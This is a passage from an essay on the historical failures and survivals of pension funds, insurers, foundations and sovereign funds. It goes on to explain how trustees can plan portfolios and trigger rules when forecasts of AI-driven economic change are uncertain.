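The insurers could not have made the same cuts earlier, because the law forbade them from reducing guaranteed payouts while they were still operating. Japan's top financial regulator argued that policyholders would do better if the cut came before the collapse, as Insurance Journal (2000) reported. Meanwhile, anxious customers were withdrawing their savings, which helped cause the collapse of Chiyoda and Kyoei. In September 2001, a government panel shelved a proposal to allow early cuts after rating agencies warned that they might treat them as defaults, according to ThinkAdvisor's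 *Japan Not To Allow Insurers To Cut Guaranteed Payouts* (2001).

In 2003 Japan allowed life insurers to cut the returns they had guaranteed on existing policies if three quarters of a policyholders' meeting agreed. No insurer had used the law by 2015. Calling such a meeting would signal that the insurer was in trouble, and customers would probably leave before the vote. Sweden's pension brake avoids this problem because it needs no vote and workers can't withdraw their money.

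Thirteen of Japan's twenty traditional insurers survived. The large ones had other income because they charged more for death cover than it cost them and kept their expenses down. Five of the sixteen mutual companies failed, as did two of the four owned by shareholders, so mutual ownership, which Equitable's critics blamed for weak oversight, doesn't explain which Japanese insurers failed.

The risk has since reversed. Libatique reports in *Japan midsize life insurers cut exposure to superlong government bonds* that these insurers are buying fewer 30- and 40-year government bonds because they expect interest rates to keep rising. Unless their promises to policyholders also come due sooner than before, they are again betting on the direction of rates.

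### Safe bonds that war and inflation destroyed

Norway had a sovereign fund long before it found oil. Parliament created the State Reserve Fund in 1904 to protect the country in a war or national disaster, and from 1906 it held 40 million kroner, equal to about a third of government spending in 1911. The government had borrowed the money and earned slightly less on it than it paid in interest. Members of parliament regarded the difference, up to about 100,000 kroner a year, as an insurance premium.

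They wanted the safest possible investments, so the fund held foreign securities such as British, French and German government bonds. Tangen compares the reputation of those bonds then to that of US Treasury bonds now. In 1911 parliament wrote the fund into the constitution, by 91 votes to 28, to stop later majorities from spending it.

The fund was meant for emergencies like the First World War, but its bonds collapsed in value when the war began. Officials kept the fund's book value at 40 million kroner by recording the bonds at their purchase price. In 1923 the finance ministry admitted that French and German bonds bought for 19.7 million were worth at most 1.13 million, which left the fund with about 22 million in total. The state had also borrowed heavily from it. Parliament unanimously repealed the constitutional clause in 1925 and closed the fund.

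The state's borrowing obeyed the wording of the constitutional clause but defeated its purpose, which was to keep the money available for an emergency. The fund's value fell for a different reason. Its managers had prepared for an emergency in Norway by buying the bonds of countries that would be fighting in the same emergency. The fund Tangen now runs spreads its money far more widely, but it too depends on foreign governments and companies paying what they owe.

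Germany's charitable foundations suffered much more. There were about 100,000 of them by the early twentieth century, and they supported the poor, the sick and the elderly. The law steered their money into "gilt-edged" investments, chiefly government bonds and mortgages, and during the war the state also pressed them to buy war bonds. The government then paid its bills by printing money.

A dollar cost about 4.2 German marks before the First World War and 17,000 marks in January 1923. By that December it cost 4.2 trillion, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Hyperinflation Heralded the Fall of German Democracy*. An endowment of a million marks, once worth about $240,000, could no longer buy a stamp. A 1925 law restored about a quarter of the face value of mortgages and far less of government bonds. By one estimate the inflation destroyed more than nine in ten foundations, though Werner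 (2015), in *Stiftungen als Teil städtischer Fürsorgesysteme in Deutschland, 1871–1945*, questions whether collapse fully describes what happened to them.

During Germany's hyperinflation in 1923, a foundation that owed an orphanage 1,000 marks a year could still have paid in full from assets that exactly matched its promise, but both the assets and the payment would have been worthless. This is the most extreme case of a solvent institution making inadequate payments, and it shows why inflation-linked bonds matter. Even those bonds depend on the government that issues them, and a state desperate enough to print trillions of marks might also have changed the price index used to calculate the payments.

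Foundations that owned land did better. The Fuggerei, a housing settlement for the poor in Augsburg, has lasted since 1521 largely on income from forests. Germany's state pension insurance also lost its reserves in the inflation, but it kept going because workers were soon paying contributions in the new currency and the government added money from taxes. This is the best historical evidence for relying on taxes, since a state that loses all its savings can still collect a share of next year's income, as long as there is income to tax.

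### A car maker and its pension fund

Studebaker, an American car maker, closed its main factory in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963. Its pension plan covered about 10,500 people there and had roughly $25 million. Studebaker had made the payments it agreed with the union, but each time the two sides raised pensions, they applied the increase to past years of work too and gave the company decades to pay for it. If a fund holds 80 against promises of 100 and the sponsor raises every pension by a tenth, the fund drops from 80% funded to 73%, which is manageable as long as the sponsor survives.

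When the plan closed, its rules set the order in which members were paid. About 3,600 people who had retired or reached 60 received their full pensions, which used up most of the money. Around 4,000 younger workers with at least ten years' service received about 15% of what their pensions were worth. Many of them were in their fifties and had worked there for more than twenty years. The remaining 2,900 workers received nothing.

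The plan's shares and bonds had not failed, but the plan depended most on Studebaker's future payments to fill its deficit, and those stopped just when workers most needed their pensions. Companies whose business AI replaces could fail their pension plans in the same way. A trustee can check for this risk by estimating how well funded the plan would be if the sponsor closed tomorrow. The same test applies to a city that pays its pension deficit out of a payroll that AI may shrink.

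Union leaders and reformers used the Studebaker workers' losses to campaign for a federal law, which Congress passed in 1974 as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. It set minimum funding standards, gave long-serving workers a firm right to their pensions, and created the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a public insurer that charges employers premiums, takes over failed plans and pays pensions up to a legal limit.

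This kind of insurance works well when one car maker fails while others prosper, but much less well if many sponsors fail for the same reason. The insurer's programme for plans shared by several employers was heading for insolvency in about 2026 until Congress voted in 2021 to rescue the weakest plans with taxpayers' money.

### How Nauru spent its phosphate money

Nauru is a Pacific island of about 10,000 people that became rich in the 1970s by exporting phosphate for fertiliser. The deposits were going to run out, so the country put part of the royalties into trusts for landowners and later generations. The trusts held around A$1.3 billion in 1991, or about A$130,000 per person. By 2002 they held around A$138 million.

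No plausible run of bad markets explains a loss that size. A fund that spends 5% a year and earns nothing after inflation still has 57% of its money after eleven years, but Nauru's trusts had about 11%. The trusts bought hotels and office buildings around the Pacific, often with borrowed money, and lent to a government that ran large deficits and operated a loss-making airline. Advisers sold them doubtful deals. The country also put money into a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. In 2004 a lender's receivers took over the remaining properties, including a Melbourne skyscraper.

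Landowners in Nauru stopped getting regular income from the trusts, and ordinary residents lost access to their savings when the national bank ran out of cash. Nauru had followed the advice to own assets abroad and had correctly expected mining wages to end. But few outsiders saw the trusts' accounts, the politicians who wanted to spend the money had influence over those meant to guard it, and independent trustees were hard to find in a population of 10,000.

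In 2015, Nauru set up a new trust fund with Australia and other donors. The donors have a say in running it, and it allows no withdrawals for nearly two decades. These rules should prevent a repeat of the old fund's failure, although they mean Nauruans have given up some control over their own savings.

### Governments that took the savings

Argentina let workers pay into private retirement accounts from 1994. By 2008 about 9.5 million people had accounts, which held roughly $30 billion, more than half of it in Argentine government bonds. That autumn, with markets falling and the government short of cash, Congress moved all the accounts into the state pension system. The government argued that it was protecting pensions from the financial crisis.

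The state credited members' years of contributions and promised them pensions at least as good as before. But workers who had owned shares and bonds now had a claim on future governments, which have changed the formula for raising pensions several times, often when inflation was high. Many of the bonds were government debt, so after the transfer the state owed that money to itself.

Hungary used a threat to move workers from private pension funds to the state system. Since 1998 it had required most new workers to pay part of their contributions into private funds, which by 2010 had about three million members and assets worth around a tenth of GDP. Under a law passed at the end of that year, members who kept their accounts would stop earning rights to a state pension, although their employers would go on paying for it. About 97% moved to the state system. The government used the assets to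 reduce public debt and pay current expenses. It had already limited the constitutional court's power to review laws on public money.

Every asset in those accounts was equally exposed to seizure, so better investment would not have helped the savers. The accounts were vulnerable because the state could find the assets, sell them easily and offer savers something in return. Both governments acted during fiscal crises, which stagnation would make more common. If a boom enriched a fund while wages stalled, governments would also face pressure to take its money, and voters might consider that fair.

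Both cases weaken the argument that a fund protects pensioners from politicians. They also weaken the argument for tax-funded pensions, because the same savers then depended on governments that had just changed the rules. A mixture seems safer, since a government would have to break its promises on both the fund and the tax-funded pension to take everything. Taking foreign assets is harder to justify to voters as a domestic rescue, but a government that controls the fund can bring those assets home too.

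### Franklin's loans and Nobel's prizes

Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and let the rest grow for another century, to about £4 million, or around $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

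When the trusts ended, Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Franklin's arithmetic was right, but people did not behave as he hoped. Some borrowers failed to repay, and as factories spread, fewer young craftsmen wanted to start their own businesses. The managers, Boston's in particular, put most of the money into ordinary investments instead. Even after adjusting for two centuries of inflation, both funds were worth many times the original gifts, and the first payout had helped found a technical school in Boston.

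Franklin's trusts, the best-known success of patient giving, had a closing date. They owed no fixed sum to anyone, so a bad decade could shrink them but not bankrupt them. For most of their life they were also too small for a government to bother seizing. The freedom to stop making loans when the loans stopped working turned out to matter more than their investments.

In his will, Alfred Nobel told his executors to invest his fortune in "safe securities" and spend the interest on prizes. In 1901 the Nobel Foundation had about 31 million kronor, and each prize was worth 150,782 kronor. Under the Foundation's rules, "safe" meant mainly bonds and secured loans, as it did under German law for foundations there. Inflation and heavy taxes then reduced what the prizes could buy. In the early 1950s a prize was slightly larger in kronor than in 1901, but it bought less than a third as much.

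The Swedish parliament exempted the Nobel Foundation from tax in 1946, and in 1953 the government let it buy shares and property. The prize regained its original purchasing power in 1991. Both changes helped, but so did four good decades for shares, so it is impossible to say how much the looser investment rules contributed. The Foundation also cut the prize by a fifth in 2012, after a poor run of returns, and raised it again later. It could do this because prize-winners, unlike bondholders or pensioners, have no claim before the prize is awarded.

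The Nobel Foundation's first fifty years are close to a controlled test of how well safe bonds support an institution whose costs rise. Apart from the years when it awarded no prize, it never missed a payment, but it became steadily less able to do what Nobel wanted.

### What the record can show

These cases are a poor sample of both survivors and failures. Suppose a thousand foundations each have a 2% chance every year of losing everything. After two hundred years about 18 are left, and a historian who studies them will find prudent trustees and sensible rules at most of them, even though they survived by luck. Among the failures, Equitable Life has a long official report because 1.5 million people had savings in it, while thousands of small funds disappeared without anyone recording why.

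Tangen makes the sweeping claim that no country has ever held on to a large financial fortune for long. One of his examples is Britain, which sold much of its foreign wealth to pay for two world wars. Later generations lost out only if they would have preferred the money to what it paid for. A reserve that a country spends on its own survival has served its purpose, unlike the Norwegian fund of 1904.

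None of these institutions faced explosive growth. The nearest experience in a large economy is probably Japan between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, when output grew by nearly 10% a year and ended up more than five times as large. A pension that only kept up with prices over that period would have shrunk, relative to the economy, to less than a fifth of its starting size. But wages rose quickly too, so trustees can't learn from that period what to do if output soars and wages stall. The record is far better evidence about stagnation, inflation and bad government.

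Rules that no one could change in time caused much of the damage. German law directed foundations into assets that inflation wiped out, Japanese law let insurers cut their guarantees only after the insurers had collapsed, and Nobel's trustees waited half a century for permission to buy shares. In Argentina and Hungary the rules were too easy to change, and a parliamentary majority could rewrite them in weeks. An institution needs its purpose to be hard to change and its investments to be easier to change, with different people in charge of each. Norway's finance ministry complained in 1923 that the constitutional clause protecting the fund had restricted the choice of investments, and parliament had to abolish the clause before it could reform what was left of the fund.

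## How can trustees plan for futures they cannot put odds on?

The textbook way to choose a portfolio is to give each possible future a probability, work out how each portfolio would do in each future, and pick the one with the best average result. The case for patient giving depends on this method, since a 1.7% chance of one particular boom was enough to make waiting better on average. The case for matching assets to promises doesn't require probabilities, because a matched fund can pay what it promised whichever future occurs.

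In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. An actuary who insures ten thousand people can use mortality tables to predict fairly closely how many will die next year. Nobody has similar data on economies transformed by AI. Trustees can estimate the odds anyway and choose the plan that does best under those estimates, or they can choose the plan whose worst result is least bad.

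### Forecasts two decades apart

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) expects a much longer wait, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel forecast when a commercial system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.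 The median superforecaster said 2047.

The definitions don't explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project's milestone is, if anything, harder to reach. Timing explains some of it, since the panel answered in April and May and the AI Futures Project published in November. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. Wording also matters. In a large survey they cite, AI researchers forecast that machines would outperform people at every task in 2047, but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116.

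Forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the first three months of 2026, one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that in August the group's forecasts had barely moved and its members felt "somewhat more confident".

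Three months later they shortened their forecasts sharply, mainly because they calculated from a METR report that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The new forecasts may well be right, but a pension fund that rebuilt its portfolio after every revision would have spent two years trading back and forth.

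Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did so by less. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This is a good reason to expect highly capable AI well before the panel's date of 2050.

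It is a much weaker reason to expect an economic boom soon, because forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment have held up so far, as Todd also notes. Trustees need to know about wages and returns, and they can infer little about either from the date on which AI passes some test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario and a 47% chance to a moderate one by 2030. Even if progress is rapid, they expect annual growth to rise only to about 4%. They disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

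That disagreement matters a lot to a fund with a wage-linked promise. In the invented example, the bonds cover 48% of the promise if wages grow 4% a year for thirty years, but 2% if wages grow 15% a year.

### Planning without a forecast

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, stopped relying on forecasts that assumed oil demand would keep growing as it had. They wrote stories about how the future might unfold, including one in which oil-producing countries limited supply and prices jumped. Exporters cut supply in October 1973, and prices roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do, and they adapted faster than most rivals. It is hard to say how much this contributed to Shell's later success, because the company had other strengths too.

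Wack's first scenarios merely combined high and low guesses, and managers found no use for them. His later ones separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. He compared this to heavy rain at the head of the Ganges, which makes a flood downstream certain several days before it arrives. A pension fund can do the same. Nearly everyone who will draw a pension in 2056 is already of working age, so the fund can estimate its number of pensioners fairly well. It cannot estimate wages or share returns as well, so its scenarios should vary those.

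In robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, analysts run a plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions without deciding which are likely. They use software to find what the plan's failures have in common, change the plan to fix them, and test it again. They ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be better only after this testing. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to prepare for climate change.

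This order makes the odds easier to discuss. People who can't agree whether a boom has a 5% or a 30% chance may still agree that it is above 1%, which is sometimes all they need to know. Sarma and colleagues argue that a forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, is little help to a decision-maker unless it also shows whether acting would change the outcome. They recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected, as defence planners do.

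A reverse stress test starts from ruin and identifies what could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test picks an event, such as a crash, and calculates the loss. British regulators began requiring banks and insurers to run reverse tests after the 2008 financial crisis. The yield buffer for LDI funds is a similar measure, because it shows how far yields would have to rise to wipe out a fund.

### Adding a fund with half of each

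The invented example compared a fund that held only bonds with one that held only shares. A fund that puts 50 into each and leaves them alone ends with 115 in stagnation, 294 on the ordinary path and 3,389 on each of the two fast paths. For each fund and each promise, the table shows the smallest share of the promise that the fund covers on any of the four paths.

| Worst result on any path | Price-linked promise | Wage-linked promise |
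|---|---|---|
| All bonds | 100% | 2% |
| Half bonds, half shares | 74% | 51% |
| All shares | 47% | 74% |

The half-and-half fund is never the worst choice, but it is not the best for either promise. Its worst path is stagnation if the promise is linked to prices, and fast shared growth if it is linked to wages. For the wage-linked promise, the mix with the best worst case holds about 86% in shares and covers at least 86% of the promise on every path.

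Probabilities change these answers surprisingly little. Suppose trustees want to keep the average unpaid part of the promise as small as possible. If the promise is price-linked, they should hold only bonds whatever odds they give the four paths, because bonds always cover it in full. If it is wage-linked, they should hold only shares, unless stagnation is at least 1.2 times as likely as fast shared growth, in which case they should hold 68% in shares. No odds justify holding less than 68% unless fast shared growth has no chance at all.

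Board members who disagree about the date of AGI could therefore still agree on two-thirds of the portfolio. Misjudging what the fund has promised to pay would cost far more, because the all-bond fund that is perfect for one promise covers only 2% of the other.

Some planners instead minimise regret, the gap between what their plan earned and what the best plan would have earned. On these paths, that rule puts about 99% in shares for either promise, because missing a boom forgoes nearly 6,500 while a bad stagnation loses only about 80. This is poor advice for a fund that owes 156 and could have secured it with bonds, because its members would suffer from any shortfall without gaining from the extra thousands.

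A serious objection to judging plans by their worst case is that it gives all the weight to one path, however unlikely, so whoever writes the list of paths largely decides the answer. If the list included human extinction, every portfolio would fail equally and the exercise would be useless. If it included a boom in which wages grow 15% a year but listed shares earn only 8.3%, the all-share fund would cover 17% of the wage-linked promise and the half-and-half fund 9%.

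A reverse stress test helps find such missing paths. The table shows the fastest wage growth each fund can keep up with over thirty years at different returns on shares.

| Return on shares a year | All bonds | Half bonds, half shares | All shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | −1% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 5% |
| 8.3% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

The half-and-half fund is therefore ruined if wages grow faster than 3.7% a year while shares earn an ordinary 5%. None of the four paths combines the two, but it could happen. In one version of the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, for example, wages end 30% above their no-AI path while the return on capital doesn't rise. Trustees who tested only a crash and a boom in shares would miss this combination.

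A fund holding only shares would keep up on that path as long as wages grew by no more than 5% a year. If wages outgrow both shares and bonds, no mix of the two is enough, and the gap has to be closed by contributions, taxes or a promise that adjusts automatically.

### Norway tests for four kinds of loss

Norway's oil fund publishes unusually detailed stress tests. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* applies four scenarios to the fund's portfolio at the end of 2025.

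| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Real assets | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −16% | −35% |
| Fragmented world | −49% | −5% | −27% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −34% | −32% |
| Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −21% | −20% |

In the AI correction, spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Investors expect lower company earnings and demand a higher return for owning shares. In the fragmented world, the economy splits into rival blocs with high tariffs, and company earnings fall permanently.

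The managers estimate how much each story would change dividend growth, inflation expectations, real interest rates, and the extra returns investors demand on shares and long bonds, then calculate what each type of asset would be worth. If the fund lost 35% of its current 22,000 billion kroner, 3% of the remainder would be about 430 billion a year, compared with the 579 billion in this year's budget.

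All but the mildest of these losses are worse than anything in the fund's historical tests. The current portfolio would lose 30% in a repeat of the 2008 crisis. The losses are still smaller than the 80% fall in shares that Tangen considered in his speech. The estimates depend heavily on the managers' judgement. The estimated loss from an AI disappointment rose from 18% to 35% in one year, according to a letter Norges Bank sent to the finance ministry in 2026. Markets had become more concentrated, and the managers had made the scenario harsher.

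Bonds help only in the AI correction, and only because the managers assume central banks would cut interest rates. In the other three scenarios, bonds and shares fall together, as they did in the first nine months of 2022. If those market moves were repeated, the fund's shares would lose 21.5% and its bonds 14.4%.

None of the published scenarios is a growth boom. In every one, bonds lose less than shares or gain while shares fall, so a board that used only these tests and wanted to keep its worst loss as small as possible would buy bonds. On the fast and shared path, that would be close to its worst choice. Norway still aims to hold 70% in shares, but a smaller fund that copied the tests might move into bonds.

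Even if a fund grows throughout a boom, the boom can strain it by raising wages so fast that the fund's payments buy less nursing or teaching. Norway could make up the difference by taxing a much richer population, but a university or a small foundation cannot tax anyone, so its stress tests should include a boom.

The fund's managers choose scenarios by weighing probability against severity, and they leave out catastrophes that seem very unlikely. That is sensible for testing a portfolio over the next few years but less suitable for AI, because the forecasters who would supply the probabilities disagree by decades.

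Norway also uses probabilities in its confidential planning for geopolitical crises. Each year Norges Bank maps the main risks, writes scenarios for them and picks indicators to watch. Every quarter it revises the odds of each course of events, partly from market prices. It runs some of the exercises jointly with the finance ministry. According to the letter, this planning has limits, because the fund will often have lost the money before it can act and is too large to sell its holdings quickly.

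### Hidden exposure and nervous investors

Britain's Pensions Regulator published guidance on AI exposure on 22 October 2026. It warns that schemes may have "hidden exposure", according to Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026). Trustees might hold a share fund, a corporate bond fund and a property fund without realising that all three depend on the same data centres.

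The regulator expects trustees to add up their direct and indirect AI exposure across all assets and test it in "severe but plausible" conditions, as Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reports. They should check whether diversification would still work if assets that usually move separately fell together, challenge their advisers, and then act in proportion to the scheme's circumstances.

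This is good advice for most British company schemes, whose pensions mainly rise with prices and whose main danger is a fall in the value of their assets. An open scheme that promises wage-linked pensions also needs to test a scenario missing from the regulator's list, in which its assets do well but wages grow even faster.

Professional investors seem no more certain than forecasters. Kolluri, Reilly and Richardson, in *Patient capital in impatient times*, interviewed investors and other experts from America, Europe, Asia and Australia for the TIAA Institute, the research arm of an American pension provider. The acknowledgements include senior people at Denmark's ATP, the Dutch manager PGGM and Singapore's sovereign fund. The investors strongly agreed that nobody knows who will win from AI, and just as strongly that waiting to find out is too risky.

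These two beliefs are compatible if an investor holds a little of everything. But many interviewees also wanted more concentrated portfolios that they could understand and explain, which is hard to reconcile with those beliefs. A fund that holds only thirty companies it can explain has a good chance of missing the few that produce most of the market's gains. The acknowledgements list only 23 people, four of them from TIAA or its investment manager, so the interviews are better evidence of how large investors talk than of how they will behave.

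One European investor said that hedging inflation "won't pay the pensions", because safe assets earn too little. That may be true of a fund in deficit, but a fund that can already afford bonds matching its pension payments can pay the pensions with them. Any risk it takes on is for some other reason.

### What a board can decide in advance

A plan made under uncertainty needs triggers for revising it. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying these to observable events, such as AI becoming able to finish several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. Either event should lead planners to revise assumptions that depend on slow progress. It would be a good reason for a board to meet, but a poor reason to sell assets, because the effect on wages and returns would still be unclear.

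Trustees should base their triggers for action mostly on the fund's own finances. The levels below are only examples, and the wage trigger comes from the half-and-half fund's breaking point.

| What the board watches | Trigger | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of bonds that match the promises | Assets reach 105% of it | Buy the bonds |
| Real wage growth, if pensions follow wages | More than 3.7% a year for three years | Raise contributions, or stop granting wage-linked pensions |
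| Pay on which contributions are charged | Falls behind prices two years running | Ask the sponsor for a fixed sum instead of a percentage of pay |
| AI exposure across all assets | Exceeds its share of the market | Reduce it, or record which promise it protects |

Norway already has such a rule for its portfolio. When shares move too far from 70% of the fund, it rebalances, selling shares after prices rise and buying them after prices fall. Suppose a fund with 70% in shares and 30% in bonds went through the AI correction. Shares would then make up only half of the fund's remaining value, and it would have to sell two fifths of its bonds to get back to 70%. Few boards would choose to do that in the middle of a crash, so it helps to agree on the rule beforehand.

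Norges Bank advises against caps on individual companies, sectors or countries. A lower cap on single companies would have reduced the fund's returns since 1994, because the fund would have had to sell shares in the companies that went on to do best. A sector cap would also miss many companies whose prices depend on AI but which the index provider classifies under other industries. The bank prefers to accept the concentration and suggests considering more unlisted assets over time.

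Rules that move money between assets after a set trigger can fail because markets move first. Suppose a fund with a wage-linked promise holds only thirty-year inflation-linked bonds, and moves everything into shares once wages have grown 15% a year for three years. If the boom lasts and bond yields haven't changed, the fund covers 69% of its promise, compared with 2% if it hadn't switched. But if yields have risen to 12% by then, the bonds have lost more than 90% of their value, and the fund covers only 5%. A fund that wants to be able to switch should hold short-dated bonds, even though they don't lock in the price-linked payment.

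A trigger can also go off by mistake. If the boom ends after those three years and stagnation follows, the fund that switched covers 52% of its promise, while one that kept its bonds pays in full. At unchanged yields, switching is worthwhile only if the boom has at least a two-in-five chance of continuing, so the board still has to judge the odds, but only once and with three years of evidence. It can limit the loss from a mistaken switch by moving a third of the money each year while wages keep growing.
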